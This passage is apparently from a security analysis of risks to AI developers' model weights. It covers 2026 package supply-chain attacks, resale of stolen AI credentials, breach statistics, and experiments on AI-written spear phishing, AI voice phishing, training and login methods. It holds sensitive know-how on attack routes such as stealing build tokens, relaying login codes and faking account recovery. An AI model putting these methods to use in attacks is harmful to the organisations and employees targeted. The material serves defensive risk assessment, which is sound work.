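| Narrow scope, with no publishing keys within the scanner's reach | After the altered scanner ran, but before it could read them |
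| Short-lived publishing keys | At the same point, unless the theft happened during a release |
| Users who accept only signed releases | After publication, but before installation |
| Users who wait three days before installing | After publication, but before installation |

For users, the simplest of these defenses is to wait before installing new versions. PyPI removed the altered versions within hours, so a machine set to ignore versions less than three days old would not have installed them. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes unless the company makes an exception. Customers who used LiteLLM's official container image were unaffected because it used package versions fixed in advance. After the attack, LiteLLM separated the stages of its build, began signing its container images and moved towards short-lived publishing keys.

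PyPI describes how such attacks feed themselves. Malware collects keys from developers' machines, some of those keys can publish other packages, and the attackers alter those packages next. The process resembles an epidemic. Suppose that 10,000 machines install an altered package, one in 2,000 of them holds a key that can publish something equally popular, and the attackers manage to use 30% of those keys before their owners revoke them. Each altered package then leads to

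10,000 × 1/2,000 × 0.3 = 1.5

further ones, and the attack grows. If half the users wait three days, the result is 0.75 and the attack dies out after about four packages in total. Nobody has measured these numbers, but the example explains why defences that are far from perfect can still stop a spread. It also makes faster revocation as useful as fewer installations, since either one lowers the product.

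Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the attacks on Trivy, LiteLLM and several other projects to one campaign. Aqua considers it plausible that the hackers known as TeamPCP attacked Trivy. The malware contained their name, though Aqua concedes that someone else could have put it there.

### When the signature was genuine

In May, another attack got past two of the controls that would have helped LiteLLM. SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for how software makers prove where a package came from, describes the attack on TanStack, a popular collection of tools for building websites. The attackers got their own code into TanStack's automated build, took the short-lived token the build was using, and published 84 altered package files without needing a permanent publishing key. The files carried valid certificates naming the right repository and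 build system, because they had come from there. The attack then spread to more than 170 packages.

A certificate of this sort records where software was built, and that record can be accurate even when an attacker has controlled the build and made the software malicious. The SLSA project argues that its stricter third level would have stopped the attack, because it keeps separate builds from influencing one another and puts the signing key out of the build's reach. The project has a stake in that conclusion, but it concedes that its standard doesn't cover the original misconfiguration. Both builds that published the altered files failed, so a simpler measure, an alert for releases from failed builds, could also have caught them within minutes.

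Short-lived keys are much safer than permanent ones, which anyone who finds them can use, perhaps years later. To use a short-lived key, an attacker must be inside the system at the right moment. But an attacker who controls the system can keep requesting new keys. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes attackers who got from a developer's computer to full control of a company's cloud account in less than 72 hours, partly by abusing the trust between the company's build service and its cloud platform.

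Two AI developers, including Mistral, were among those affected. The attack on Mistral involved one developer's device and led to altered versions of the software customers use to connect to its models. Mistral removed these versions after about three hours (Mistral, 2026). TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that the company confirmed the compromise of a code management system, and that TeamPCP advertised stolen files. Mistral said that its core repositories, hosted services and research environments were unaffected.

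At OpenAI, the malware reached two employees' devices and took a limited number of credentials from the code repositories those employees could open. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the repositories also held the certificates the company uses to sign its apps. A thief with a working certificate could try to pass off a malicious program as ChatGPT. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had done this or that the attackers had compromised its intellectual property. It replaced the certificates and required Mac users to update. OpenAI had been introducing a minimum age for new packages after an earlier attack, but the two devices didn't yet have the setting.

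This seems to be the closest the package attacks came to a leading developer's weights, though they still fell short. The attackers reached employees' laptops and some of their code without sending them any messages. Whether that access could lead to weights would depend on the same permissions and egress limits that a phisher would face.

Package indexes have begun to limit what an attacker can do with a stolen key. PyPI now refuses new files for releases more than 14 days old (Willison, 2026), so an attacker can no longer add malicious files to an old release that users already trust. PyPI knew of no attack that had used this method.

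### The trade in stolen model access

Criminals have found an easier way to make money from AI credentials than stealing weights. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on 2 November with Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, describes attackers who use other companies' accounts to run models at those companies' expense. Some victims faced charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and the totals reached $1 million. Fireworks presented its own October breaches as part of this trend.

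One group breaks in, and another runs what Google calls an LLM Mixer, a service that pools stolen access and resells it. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes one such service, Jet Night, which charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of supposedly top models. A similar legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250, and Google reasons that Jet Night can profit at its price only by using stolen keys. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that UNC6780, which has also altered software packages, sells the AI credentials it collects to other criminals. Techzine reports that average prices for AI accounts doubled in 2026.

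Someone who supplied Jet Night with stolen keys made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million, or about $2 a request. At that rate, charges would reach $100,000 in about 48 minutes. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* gives a figure of six minutes, but none of Google's published examples supports it.

Some of the attackers collected API keys from public GitHub repositories, but most often they started with a stolen cloud credential. At least one group also set up a fake sign-up page for a community of AI users and tricked visitors into pasting in data that contained an active access token. Google's findings include both social engineering and exposed or stolen keys, but the keys are much more prominent.

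Revoking a leaked key stops the theft if the attacker has no other access. Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because victims had cut off its access. But the group with the false sign-up page also tried to create more keys in its victims' accounts, and another attacker kept creating and deleting service accounts to get around usage limits. Revoking one key at a time will not stop attackers like these. The company has to remove the permission to create new keys, and a hard spending cap limits the loss in the meantime.

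None of this gives anyone the weights, because most of the victims are customers who rent a model, and their keys can only query it. Even a thief with administrator access to a customer's entire cloud account would have only the customer's rights, which don't include downloading someone else's model.

A thief could try to distil the model from its answers, but a single stolen key is unlikely to last long enough. Techzine reports that some campaigns to copy Google's models this way used more than 100 million prompts. At the pace of the Jet Night case, that many prompts would take about 67 days without a break and add around $200 million to victims' bills. Shorter prompts would cost far less, and an attacker could spread them over many accounts.

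A company that keeps its own model can have it stolen directly. SiliconANGLE reports that Google described in September how extortionists stole drug research and a proprietary model from a healthcare organisation and threatened to publish both. A credential for the storage holding such a model could be enough to copy it, because no outside developer controls access to the file.

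## What breach statistics say about how attackers get in

Case reports and key scans show what attackers can do, but not which methods they use most often. Several security firms publish yearly counts of how breaches began across all industries. In the largest of these counts, the most common first step is exploiting a software flaw, not deceiving an employee, which is evidence against the claim.

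### Three sets of breaches

The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) from Verizon, an American telecommunications company, covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if data is confirmed to have reached someone unauthorised. Almost a hundred organisations contribute data, including forensics firms, law-enforcement agencies and insurance brokers, according to the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026).

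Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of the firm's investigations in 2025. It doesn't give the number of cases, and its percentages leave out those in which investigators couldn't tell how the attackers got in. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) comes from Unit 42, the security company's response team, which handled more than 750 major incidents in 2025 at large organisations that had called for help.

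| | Verizon | Mandiant | Palo Alto Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 31% | 32% | 22% |
| Phishing | 16% | 6% (email only) | 22% |
| Voice phishing | Within 6% for live deception | 11% | — |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | 9% | Within a 65% "identity" group |
| Third party | 48% (overlaps with other rows) | 5% | — |

Software flaws are the most common way in according to Verizon's and Mandiant's figures, and they tie with phishing in Palo Alto Networks'. But the claim covers leaked keys as well as deception, so adding the deception and credential rows together gives a fairer comparison. The combined share is 35% in Verizon's data, slightly more than flaws, and 26% in Mandiant's, where flaws still lead.

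The 65% from Palo Alto Networks is much weaker support for the claim than it appears. Help Net Security's *One stolen credential is all it takes to compromise everything* (2026) lists phishing, stolen credentials, brute force (guessing passwords in bulk) and insiders as part of that figure. It therefore combines four methods, while the 22% for flaws covers only one. Brute force also requires neither a deceived employee nor a leaked key.

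Smaller counts also differ on how attackers most often get in. Sophos (2026), another security company, found that identity-related causes dominated its cases. In Cisco Talos's quarterly reports, software flaws led in the second half of 2025, but phishing returned to first place in early 2026, with over a third of the cases whose first step was known.

### Why the counts differ

The largest gap in the table, between Verizon's 48% and Mandiant's 5% for third parties, is mostly due to different definitions. Mandiant counts a case only if the attacker broke into one organisation and used that foothold to reach another. Verizon also counts cases in which the attacker exploited a flaw in a product the victim had bought. Verizon says most of its software-flaw cases are of this kind, so the same breach often appears in both the software-flaw and third-party rows. Without those cases, Verizon's third-party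 figure would probably be between a fifth and a third of breaches.

Credentials are harder to classify because the earliest event investigators can see is often an attacker logging in with a working password. Mandiant's category covers passwords collected by malware, left in a database or code repository, or bought from other criminals, so leaked keys of the kind that GitGuardian and Wiz scan for are not counted separately. Some of the passwords must also have come from phishing months earlier, perhaps at a different company.

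Another 10% of Mandiant's cases began with what it calls prior compromise, meaning that one group had already broken in and passed its access to another. Phishing by email and telephone accounts for 17% of all cases if none of these or the stolen-credential cases began with phishing, and for 36%, more than software flaws, if all of them did. The true share is probably somewhere in between.

Breach statistics leave out some attackers' first steps. Orlando (2026), in *What the Verizon DBIR tells us about how breaches happen in 2026*, points out that the four methods Verizon highlights add up to only 66%. Orlando works for Push Security, which sells protection against stolen logins, but the arithmetic is right. It isn't obvious which method's share would rise most if the missing cases were included. Mandiant notes that network devices keep few traces of an intrusion, which would hide some attacks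 that used software flaws. An attacker's call to an employee's own phone may also leave no trace on company systems.

Verizon leaves deliberate misuse by insiders out of its figures on how attackers get in, while Mandiant includes insiders and puts them at 6%, level with email phishing. Most of the insiders Mandiant counted were North Korean IT workers using false or stolen identities, so many of these cases also involved deception.

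Verizon also changed how it gathers data. It now collects more in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns, and the number of breaches nearly doubled from 12,195 the year before, according to SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). One flaw in widely used business software can produce many victims in a few weeks, and each victim counts as a breach. Part of the recent rise in software flaws as a way in may come from this change in collection. Palo Alto Networks changed its collection method too, so small changes in its figures don't mean much.

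### From email to the telephone

The share of breaches that began with a software flaw was rising before Verizon's latest change. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024) found that this share had almost tripled in a year, largely because of a flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit and other similar flaws. Orlando gives the share as 15% in that edition and 20% in the next, before it reached 31% in 2026.

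Over the last of those years, the share of breaches that began with credential abuse fell from 22% to 13%. Verizon attributes 3 points of the fall to a new category for live deception, so the comparable figure is 16%. The smaller share doesn't necessarily mean that attackers are giving up the method, because Verizon's whole collection grew and the number of these breaches in it rose from fewer than 2,700 to about 3,200.

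Attackers got in through email phishing in 22% of Mandiant's cases in 2022, 17% in 2023, 14% in 2024 and 6% in 2025. Voice phishing reached 11% in 2025 and became the second most common way in. Together the two made up 17% in 2025, the same as email phishing alone in 2023. Much of the apparent decline in phishing is therefore probably a switch from email to voice.

Verizon's data doesn't show the same shift. Phishing stayed at 16%, and live deception, which Verizon calls pretexting, was roughly level at 6%. The two companies' categories don't match exactly, because Verizon counts text messages as phishing and long email conversations as pretexting. A few busy groups may also account for much of Mandiant's figure. One spent the first half of 2025 calling employees and persuading them to give up credentials and approve a doctored version of a business application that could then access their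 company's data. Another posed as employees and asked help desks to reset passwords and change the second factor used to log in.

Hardware keys would not reliably stop either group, because neither method depends on a fake login page. Spam filters and training on suspicious emails don't help with a phone call. Verizon reports that in simulated attacks, the median success rate was 40% higher by voice or text message than by email. Orlando gives the rates as 2% and 1.4%, and Verizon's sample had only 35 such campaigns, so the difference is suggestive at best.

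Mandiant's separate figures for break-ins to cloud systems give the claim its strongest support. Of these break-ins, 23% started with voice phishing, 15% with email phishing and only 6% with software flaws. One likely reason is that the cloud provider maintains much of the underlying software, which leaves the customer's logins as the easier target. The cloud figures are relevant to a developer that trains or stores its models on rented machines, but the general figures may be a better guide for one with its own data centre and network equipment.

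### Faster attacks on software flaws

Mandiant also measures how long after a patch's release attackers start exploiting the flaw it fixes. The average fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative figure means that attacks began, on average, before the patch was released. Most of the drop came before AI was good at finding flaws, so AI can't be the main cause.

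AI does seem to be adding to the pressure on defenders. Palo Alto Networks found that attackers start scanning for a newly announced flaw within 15 minutes, and it says they are automating how they turn announcements into attacks. Verizon found that the median time to completely fix a flaw that the US government lists as one attackers are already using rose from 32 to 43 days in 2025. The median organisation also had 16 of these flaws to fix, up from 11.

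Verizon worked with Anthropic to study 793 attackers Anthropic had acted against for misusing its models between March 2025 and February 2026. Of the techniques for getting in that they sought AI help with, 44% involved phishing and 32% involved software flaws. These figures cover only requests from users Anthropic caught, and they don't show which attacks worked. Mandiant didn't consider 2025 a year when breaches resulted directly from AI.

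All three sets of breaches end in 2025, several months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Models as skilled at hacking as Mythos could make unknown flaws much easier to find, which would weaken one of the best arguments that deception takes less effort. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, so the effect on the next set of figures is hard to predict.

### Share of breaches and chance of success

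Even a perfect count of breaches would not say which attack is most likely to work. The count contains only successes, and a common method may simply be one that attackers try very often. In this invented example, phishing causes most of the breaches but is much less likely to succeed on any one attempt:

| Method | Attempts | Successes | Success rate | Share of breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 900 | 9 | 1% | 75% |
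| Software flaws | 30 | 3 | 10% | 25% |

A method's share of breaches depends on how often attackers try it and how often it works, compared with every other method. Suppose phishing causes nine breaches and 30 attempts to exploit software flaws cause three, so phishing's share is 75%. If attackers tried software flaws 90 times at the same success rate, flaws would also cause nine breaches, and phishing's share would drop to 50% even though its success rate hadn't changed.

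Two of the reports draw conclusions about success rates that depend on the number of attempts, which nobody knows. Palo Alto Networks says that phishing and software flaws are level "because both methods work incredibly well", and that AI is making phishing more successful. Verizon notes that phishing's share has barely moved and suggests that AI may not be raising its success rate against companies. Either could be right, because the shares alone don't show how often attempts succeed.

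The answer also depends on whether an attempt means one phishing message or a whole campaign. Suppose the 900 messages were sent in ten campaigns of 90, and each message independently had a 1% chance of success. Each campaign would then have about a 60% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99⁹⁰), six times the 10% chance for an attempt on a software flaw. The 60% is too high if a single warning can alert the whole company, but the 1% and the 10% still aren't directly comparable, because the 1% is the chance for one message rather than a whole campaign.

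Cost can also reverse the comparison. If a phishing message costs $20 and works 1% of the time, each success costs $2,000 on average. If an attempt on a flaw costs $5,000 and works 10% of the time, each success costs $50,000. Breach counts don't show how much attackers spent.

### Applying the figures to an AI developer

Most of the attackers in these reports probably had no interest in model weights. In the largest category of Verizon's breaches (60% of the total), 88% of the attackers wanted money and 12% were spies. Among the groups that Mandiant encountered, 41% sought money, 16% engaged in espionage, and another 37% had unknown aims.

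The general figures may overstate how much software flaws matter for a theft of weights. A criminal who wants money can search the internet for unpatched servers and attack whichever companies have them, but a thief who wants one developer's model has to target that developer. The developer will certainly have employees, but it may have no unpatched server.

But the attackers most likely to want weights include states, and some of them have been moving towards exploiting software flaws. Palo Alto Networks describes Chinese groups turning from email to databases, servers and the software that runs virtual machines. Mandiant tracked a China-linked group that exploited two previously unknown flaws in the same remote-access product within three months. Methods differ between states, however, and North Korean and Iranian groups made heavy use of false job offers and invented identities.

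How attackers get in also varies by type of company. In Verizon's industry figures, attackers got in through software flaws in 38% of breaches in manufacturing but only 22% in finance, where phishing was close behind at 20%. Palo Alto Networks found that flaws were a more common way into the largest companies than phishing, at 26% to 17%, and suggests that better filters, training and login controls had reduced phishing there. A leading AI developer with strong login controls might show a similar pattern. None of the reports gives separate figures for AI developers, and there may be too few such companies for a percentage to mean much.

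These figures also cover only how attackers first got in. Attackers abused credentials at some stage in 39% of the breaches Verizon studied, three times the share that began with credential abuse. After exploiting the remote-access product, the group Mandiant followed took working logins from the device's settings and searched internal documents for more passwords. If a theft of weights began this way, the statistics would list the software flaw as the cause, even if the attackers opened the storage with a password from an old document.

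## Experiments on phishing, training and login methods

Breach counts leave out the attacks that failed, so they can't show how often deception works. Researchers who send phishing messages themselves know how many people received one and how many resisted. Their experiments are somewhat less realistic than actual attacks, because they have to protect the people they deceive.

### AI-written emails

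*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested four kinds of phishing email on 101 people, recruited in and around universities with a $5 gift card. The researchers told the volunteers to expect targeted marketing emails and randomly assigned each person one kind of phishing email. Among people sent an adapted spam message, 12% clicked the link, compared with 54% of those sent an email written by human experts. The click rate was also 54% when a program looked up each person online and had the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the email, and 56% when a human could correct the program's work.

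With only about 25 people in each group, a measured rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate of about 35% to 71%, so the experiment could easily have missed a sizeable difference between the AI and the experts. The experts also wrote a single email for their whole group, while the AI tailored each of its emails to one person. The 2026 journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, reports the same click rates from the same number of people, so it doesn't add a second experiment.

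In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on the staff of a German university. They used small open models that fit on a single graphics processor. For comparison, a senior researcher wrote 100 tailored emails by hand.

| Kind of email | Delivered | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored by AI | 3,177 | 10.4% |
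| Tailored by the researcher | 99 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 4.1% |

(The paper gives 10.0% for the first row because it divides by emails sent. The table divides by emails delivered, as the paper does for the other rows.)

Tailoring emails with AI raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.8 among people with public information online. Czybik and colleagues conclude that it almost triples the rate, but everyone who got a tailored email in their comparison had such information, while most of those who got a generic one did not. The factor of 1.8 comes from comparing the tailored group with about 600 people who had public information but received generic emails as a check. Roughly 6% of those 600 clicked.

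Tailoring hardly helped with the people who had the most information online. Only 6.3% of them clicked on a tailored email, about one percentage point more than on a generic one. The models tended to paraphrase long profiles and drift away from the details that would have made an email convincing. Stronger models might avoid this, and those in both experiments are weak by the standards of late 2026. The researcher's 24.2% click rate is perhaps a better guide to what a good model could achieve, though it is based on only 24 clicks.

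The clearest benefit of AI was its low cost. Czybik and colleagues paid about 3 cents per tailored email, while the researcher spent seven minutes on each email written by hand. At that rate, AI would save a criminal with 10,000 targets more than 1,000 hours. But a spy who wants one developer's weights may have only 20 useful targets and could write to all of them by hand in under two and a half hours. These savings therefore matter much less for stealing weights than for ordinary crime.

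Other researchers ask people to rate emails instead of trying to deceive them. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), one group rated AI-written emails and another rated real phishing emails, because testing the AI's emails on their intended targets would raise substantial ethical concerns. Ratings can show that an email looks plausible, but they don't measure how often it would fool busy people who aren't expecting a test.

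There is less evidence about phone calls. Figueiredo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-Automated Vishing Attacks*, built a system that could hold a phone conversation and tested it on 240 people. It persuaded many of them to reveal sensitive information, including some whom the researchers had explicitly warned. Because this was a controlled experiment, it shows that a machine can run such a call but not how often the call would succeed against employees at work.

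### From a click to a password

A click may do no damage if the employee then becomes suspicious and closes the page. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) is one of the few studies to measure what employees do after clicking. For the study, a company in logistics, transport and finance sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. The employees clicked on 5.67% of the emails and took a dangerous action, such as entering a password or enabling a program hidden in an attachment, in response to 4.14%.

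This suggests that nearly three quarters of people who click go on to do something dangerous, but the true share is probably lower. For the three emails with attachments, the company couldn't see who had only opened the file, so the researchers counted only the dangerous actions as clicks. The company also didn't check the passwords employees typed in, and some may have been fake.

If the same share of people had gone on to enter a password in the German experiment, the AI-tailored emails would have obtained one from about 7.6% of recipients. This rough upper estimate combines results from two very different workplaces, but it is higher than the 3% used for an engineer in the invented attack path, so that example wasn't exaggerated for a company with ordinary logins.

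### Two trials of training

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who falls for one. Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested this practice at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025). They randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of training page or to a control group that saw only an error message. Lain and colleagues had also compared employees who saw a training page with employees who didn't.

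| | Lain and colleagues | Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 14,733 company employees | 19,789 hospital employees |
| Length | 15 months | 8 months |
| Training after a mistake | One voluntary web page | Static or interactive web pages |
| Mistake counted | Dangerous action | Click |
| Effect of training | 27% more dangerous actions | 1.7 percentage points fewer clicks |

The training had a statistically solid but small effect at the hospital. Averaged over the ten emails, the click rate was 13.8% in the control group and 12.0% in the trained groups. If each person responded independently, an attacker who wrote to 20 people would have about a 95% chance of at least one click without the training and 92% with it.

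The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of the hospital's staff clicked on a false Outlook password notice, but nearly 31% clicked on an announcement about vacation policy. If a company sends a hard-to-spot email in January and an easy one in June, its training may appear to have worked even if staff learned nothing. To separate the effect of training from that of the emails, the company needs an untrained group that receives the same emails at the same time. Measuring the click rate before training begins, as *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) did in a year-long company programme, isn't enough on its own.

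The reason training made things worse in the earlier study is less clear. Some employees may have misunderstood the training page. In a survey afterwards, 43% of those who remembered the page said seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% thought the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 people completed the survey, so this explanation is tentative.

The hospital study points to a difference between reading and practice. Employees who had completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later phishing email than those who had received the exercise but not finished it. With static pages, each additional completed session was associated with 18.5% higher odds. But employees were not assigned to finish the exercise, and those who did may have been more careful to begin with. More than half of all training sessions ended within ten seconds.

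Ho and colleagues also found no link between how recently employees had taken the hospital's mandatory annual course and how often they clicked. This is only weak evidence against the course, because if its benefit lasted all year, people who took it last month would do no better than people who took it ten months ago. They consider such a lasting benefit unlikely because earlier studies found that what people learn from such courses fades within months.

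### What employees notice

Defenders of training can reply that these trials tested poor training or measured the wrong outcome. Dawkins and Haney (2026) discussed the dispute with three experts in *Beyond the Click*, covering why many programmes fail and how to measure success better. Some evidence suggests that a different method can work. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) lists a 2017 university trial that compared mindfulness training, which teaches people to pause and think about a message, with rule-based training and no training. Ten days later, the mindfulness group was the least likely to fall for a request for university passwords. The trial doesn't show whether the effect would last.

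The best argument for involving employees is that a single report of an attack can warn the whole company. Lain and colleagues added a reporting button to a company's email program and found that about 10% of reports arrived within five minutes of an email and 30 to 40% within half an hour. Employees kept using the button throughout the study, and those who received feedback after reporting a malicious email reported more. In the study's last five months, the reports could have exposed 252 large real campaigns soon after they began. A second filter checked most reports automatically, leaving only one or two a day for the IT department.

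The company's frequent computer users reported 22% of the fake emails. If 40 engineers reported them at the same rate, there would be about a 59% chance of a report within five minutes and a 96% chance within half an hour. A report would probably come too late to prevent a login, since an attacker who relays a code uses it at once. It may still come early enough to protect the weights, because copying a terabyte can take most of a day. A security team that cancelled the stolen session within an hour would stop most of the transfer.

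An attacker can reduce this risk by writing to fewer people. With five targets, the chance of a report within half an hour falls to about 33%. A well-tailored email may also draw fewer reports than the fairly ordinary ones in the study. Reports sent at night give no early warning if nobody reads them until morning.

The value of employees' reports doesn't justify the usual training, though. In *Does Phishing Training Work?* (2025), Rozema and Davis describe a trial at an American financial technology company, whose workforce probably resembles an AI developer's more than a hospital's workforce does. In a fuller paper on 12,511 employees, *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (2025), they found that training had no significant effect on clicking or reporting. Someone reported the email before anyone clicked in 36 to 55% of the campaigns, so employees gave useful early warning, but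 not because of the training.

Warnings on suspicious emails worked better. Lain and colleagues counted 2,994 dangerous actions among employees who saw no warnings, 998 among those who saw a short warning and 893 among those who saw a detailed one. The groups were about the same size, so either warning cut dangerous actions by around two thirds. The effect might be smaller in everyday use. The company put these warnings only on its fake emails, and some employees may have learned that a warning meant a test. Outside the experiment, staff would also see warnings on harmless emails and might start to ignore them.

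A filter has to recognise an email as suspicious before it can add a warning. The German university's commercial filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails in the experiment. Heiding and colleagues got better results by asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet whether emails were suspicious. It caught 97% of 363 phishing emails and flagged none of the 18 legitimate ones, but 18 is too few to show that false alarms are rare. A filter that wrongly flagged one legitimate email in ten would be impractical for a company, yet it would still have about a 15% chance of flagging none of the 18.

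### Codes, prompts and keys

Training tries to prevent the mistake, while a second factor limits what an attacker can do with a stolen password. Some of the best measurements come from Google. Doerfler and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, studied more than 350,000 real attempts to hijack Google accounts. Google published these results from the research:

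| Extra step at login | Bulk phishing stopped | Targeted attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the owner's phone | 99% | 90% |
| Hardware key | 100% | 100% |

A prompt asks the account owner to approve a login with a tap. A fake site has no code to collect, but the owner can still approve an attacker's login by mistake. The gap between prompts and text-message codes is much wider for targeted attacks than for bulk ones, and wider still when the attacker has several targets. At these rates, an attacker who already has three engineers' passwords would have a 56% chance of getting past at least one text-message code and a 27% chance of getting past at least one prompt.

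Google didn't assign people to these methods at random, and people who buy a hardware key are probably more careful than average. The rates for codes may also overstate the protection they give now, since services that relay codes have become cheap. The result for hardware keys is less likely to be out of date, because a more convincing fake page doesn't help an attacker get past them.

In *How Effective Is Multifactor Authentication at Deterring Cyberattacks?*, Meyer and colleagues (2023) estimated from Microsoft's business accounts that having a second factor reduced the risk of compromise by 99.2%, and by 98.6% when the password had already leaked. Codes and prompts from an app did better than text messages. These figures cover every kind of attack on ordinary business accounts, including bulk guessing and reuse of passwords, which almost any second factor stops. Google's 76% is therefore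 more relevant to an engineer whom an attacker has singled out.

Two examples from technology companies support the case for hardware keys. In 2018, Google told the journalist Brian Krebs that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring keys in early 2017. This is the company's own claim, and there was no comparison group. In 2022, at least 76 employees of the internet company Cloudflare received false text messages about their logins, and three typed their passwords into the attackers' page. The page could relay one-time codes, but Cloudflare required hardware keys, so the attackers couldn't log in. In what seemed to be the same campaign, attackers obtained customer data from the communications company Twilio.

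Three out of 76 is about 4%, similar to the rate of dangerous actions that Lain and colleagues measured. Cloudflare's staff were apparently no harder to deceive than ordinary office workers, but the attackers gained much less by deceiving them.

Passkeys are tied to the genuine site in the same way as hardware keys, so they should resist phishing pages equally well. Much of the published evidence on them concerns how easily people can log in, not how many attacks they stop. If a passkey is synced across several devices, its security also depends on the account that syncs it, because an attacker who takes over that account may be able to obtain the passkey.

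### Ways around the login

People lose hardware keys and break phones, so companies need a way to let them back into their accounts. Doerfler and colleagues found that 52% of legitimate users failed when Google asked for extra proof of identity, though 97% got into their accounts soon afterward. A company with thousands of employees will therefore handle many genuine recovery requests, and an attacker can hide a fake one among them. If employees who lose a hardware key can recover their accounts with a text-message code, an attacker can pretend to have lost the key and then needs to obtain only the code.

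A help desk that can replace a key or reset a password has to decide whether a caller is genuine, often without having met the employee. Questions about a manager's name or a date of birth are weak protection, because the answers may be online or in data from an earlier breach. Calling back on a number already on file, asking the employee's manager to confirm, or requiring a visit in person is safer. These checks will delay some engineers with a real emergency, so staff need permission to refuse a caller who is in a hurry.

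Malware can still steal a session token after a genuine login. Cloudflare's attackers planned for something similar by setting up their phishing page to download remote-control software as well. An employee can also approve a malicious application, which then gets its own token, of the kind Context.ai held at Vercel. That token may keep working after the employee changes the password. The studies of login methods count only attacks on the login itself, so their 100% figure for hardware keys doesn't cover these routes.

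### Would MLOps engineers do better?

None of the experiments tested the engineers who run an AI developer's training pipeline. Lain and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results apply to companies of specialised IT workers, but their data give little reason to expect such workers to be immune. Employees who used computers all day, including IT staff, did not make significantly fewer mistakes than those who rarely used one. The clearest difference was that employees who worked mainly with a single specialised program did worse than both groups. The frequent users, however, reported fake emails at least twice as often as the others.

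An engineer may spot a strange web address more quickly than a nurse. But MLOps staff also receive many automated messages about failed jobs, expiring credentials and access requests, and a fake one could be hard to distinguish from the rest. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger. Even if engineers gave up a password only 1% of the time, an attacker with 40 independent targets would have a 33% chance of getting at least one password.

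An attacker can also keep trying. In the first month of an experiment at UC San Diego Health, 9.7% of employees clicked on a fake email. By the eighth month, 56% had clicked at least once, including hundreds who hadn't clicked on any of the first seven emails. A single test therefore won't identify all the employees a company needs to protect.

Ethics rules affect the measured rates in both directions. The German university warned its staff about the exercise before it started, which probably made them more careful, and the researchers reviewed every email. Lain and colleagues had planned another email imitating a request from the chief executive, but the company cancelled it after it caused confusion. A real attacker would have no such limits and could combine emails and phone calls over several weeks. However, the German university and UC San Diego Health both made sure their filters let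 the messages through. Heiding and colleagues' volunteers were expecting emails from strangers, so their 54% rate is probably too high for employees at work. The rates from the larger studies could still be too low for a patient attacker with a few well-chosen targets.

### Turning the evidence into a risk estimate

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose combining such evidence in a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows showing which uncertain quantities influence others. Each possible state of a quantity has a probability that depends on the states of the quantities influencing it. In their example, the quality of AI-written text and the strength of email filters both affect whether an employee opens a malicious email.

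They present the network as an illustration and don't calculate a risk from it. A much simpler version with numbers shows how the method works:

P(click) = P(delivered) × [P(tailored) × P(click if tailored) + P(generic) × P(click if generic)]

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The filter lets the email through | 60% | Guess |
| The attacker tailors the email with AI | 50% | Guess |
| The employee clicks on a tailored email | 10.4% | Czybik and colleagues |
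| The employee clicks on a generic email | 6% | Czybik and colleagues, approximate |

The result is 0.6 × (0.5 × 0.104 + 0.5 × 0.06), or about 4.9%. Replacing the rates of 10.4% and 6% with Heiding and colleagues' 54% and 12% raises it to 19.8%. Both pairs come from real experiments, but the choice between them changes the result fourfold. The result also depends on the guessed inputs. If the filter let everything through, as the German university's almost did, the first result would rise to 8.2%.

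An analyst can also use the network to work backwards from an event to its likely cause. If an employee has clicked, the chance that the email was tailored rises from 50% to 63% with the German figures, because tailored emails get more clicks. With new evidence, such as a survey of how many attackers use AI, the analyst can replace one guess and recalculate the rest.

To estimate the risk to weights from click rates, an analyst would have to add the later steps of the path calculation, from the login to the egress limit, and no experiment has measured those at an AI developer. The first step is also uncertain, because Jackson and colleagues' example ends with an employee opening an email, while the experiments count clicks on a link. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard method for turning test results into probabilities, and that industry reports may exaggerate threats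 such as phishing to increase demand for security products.

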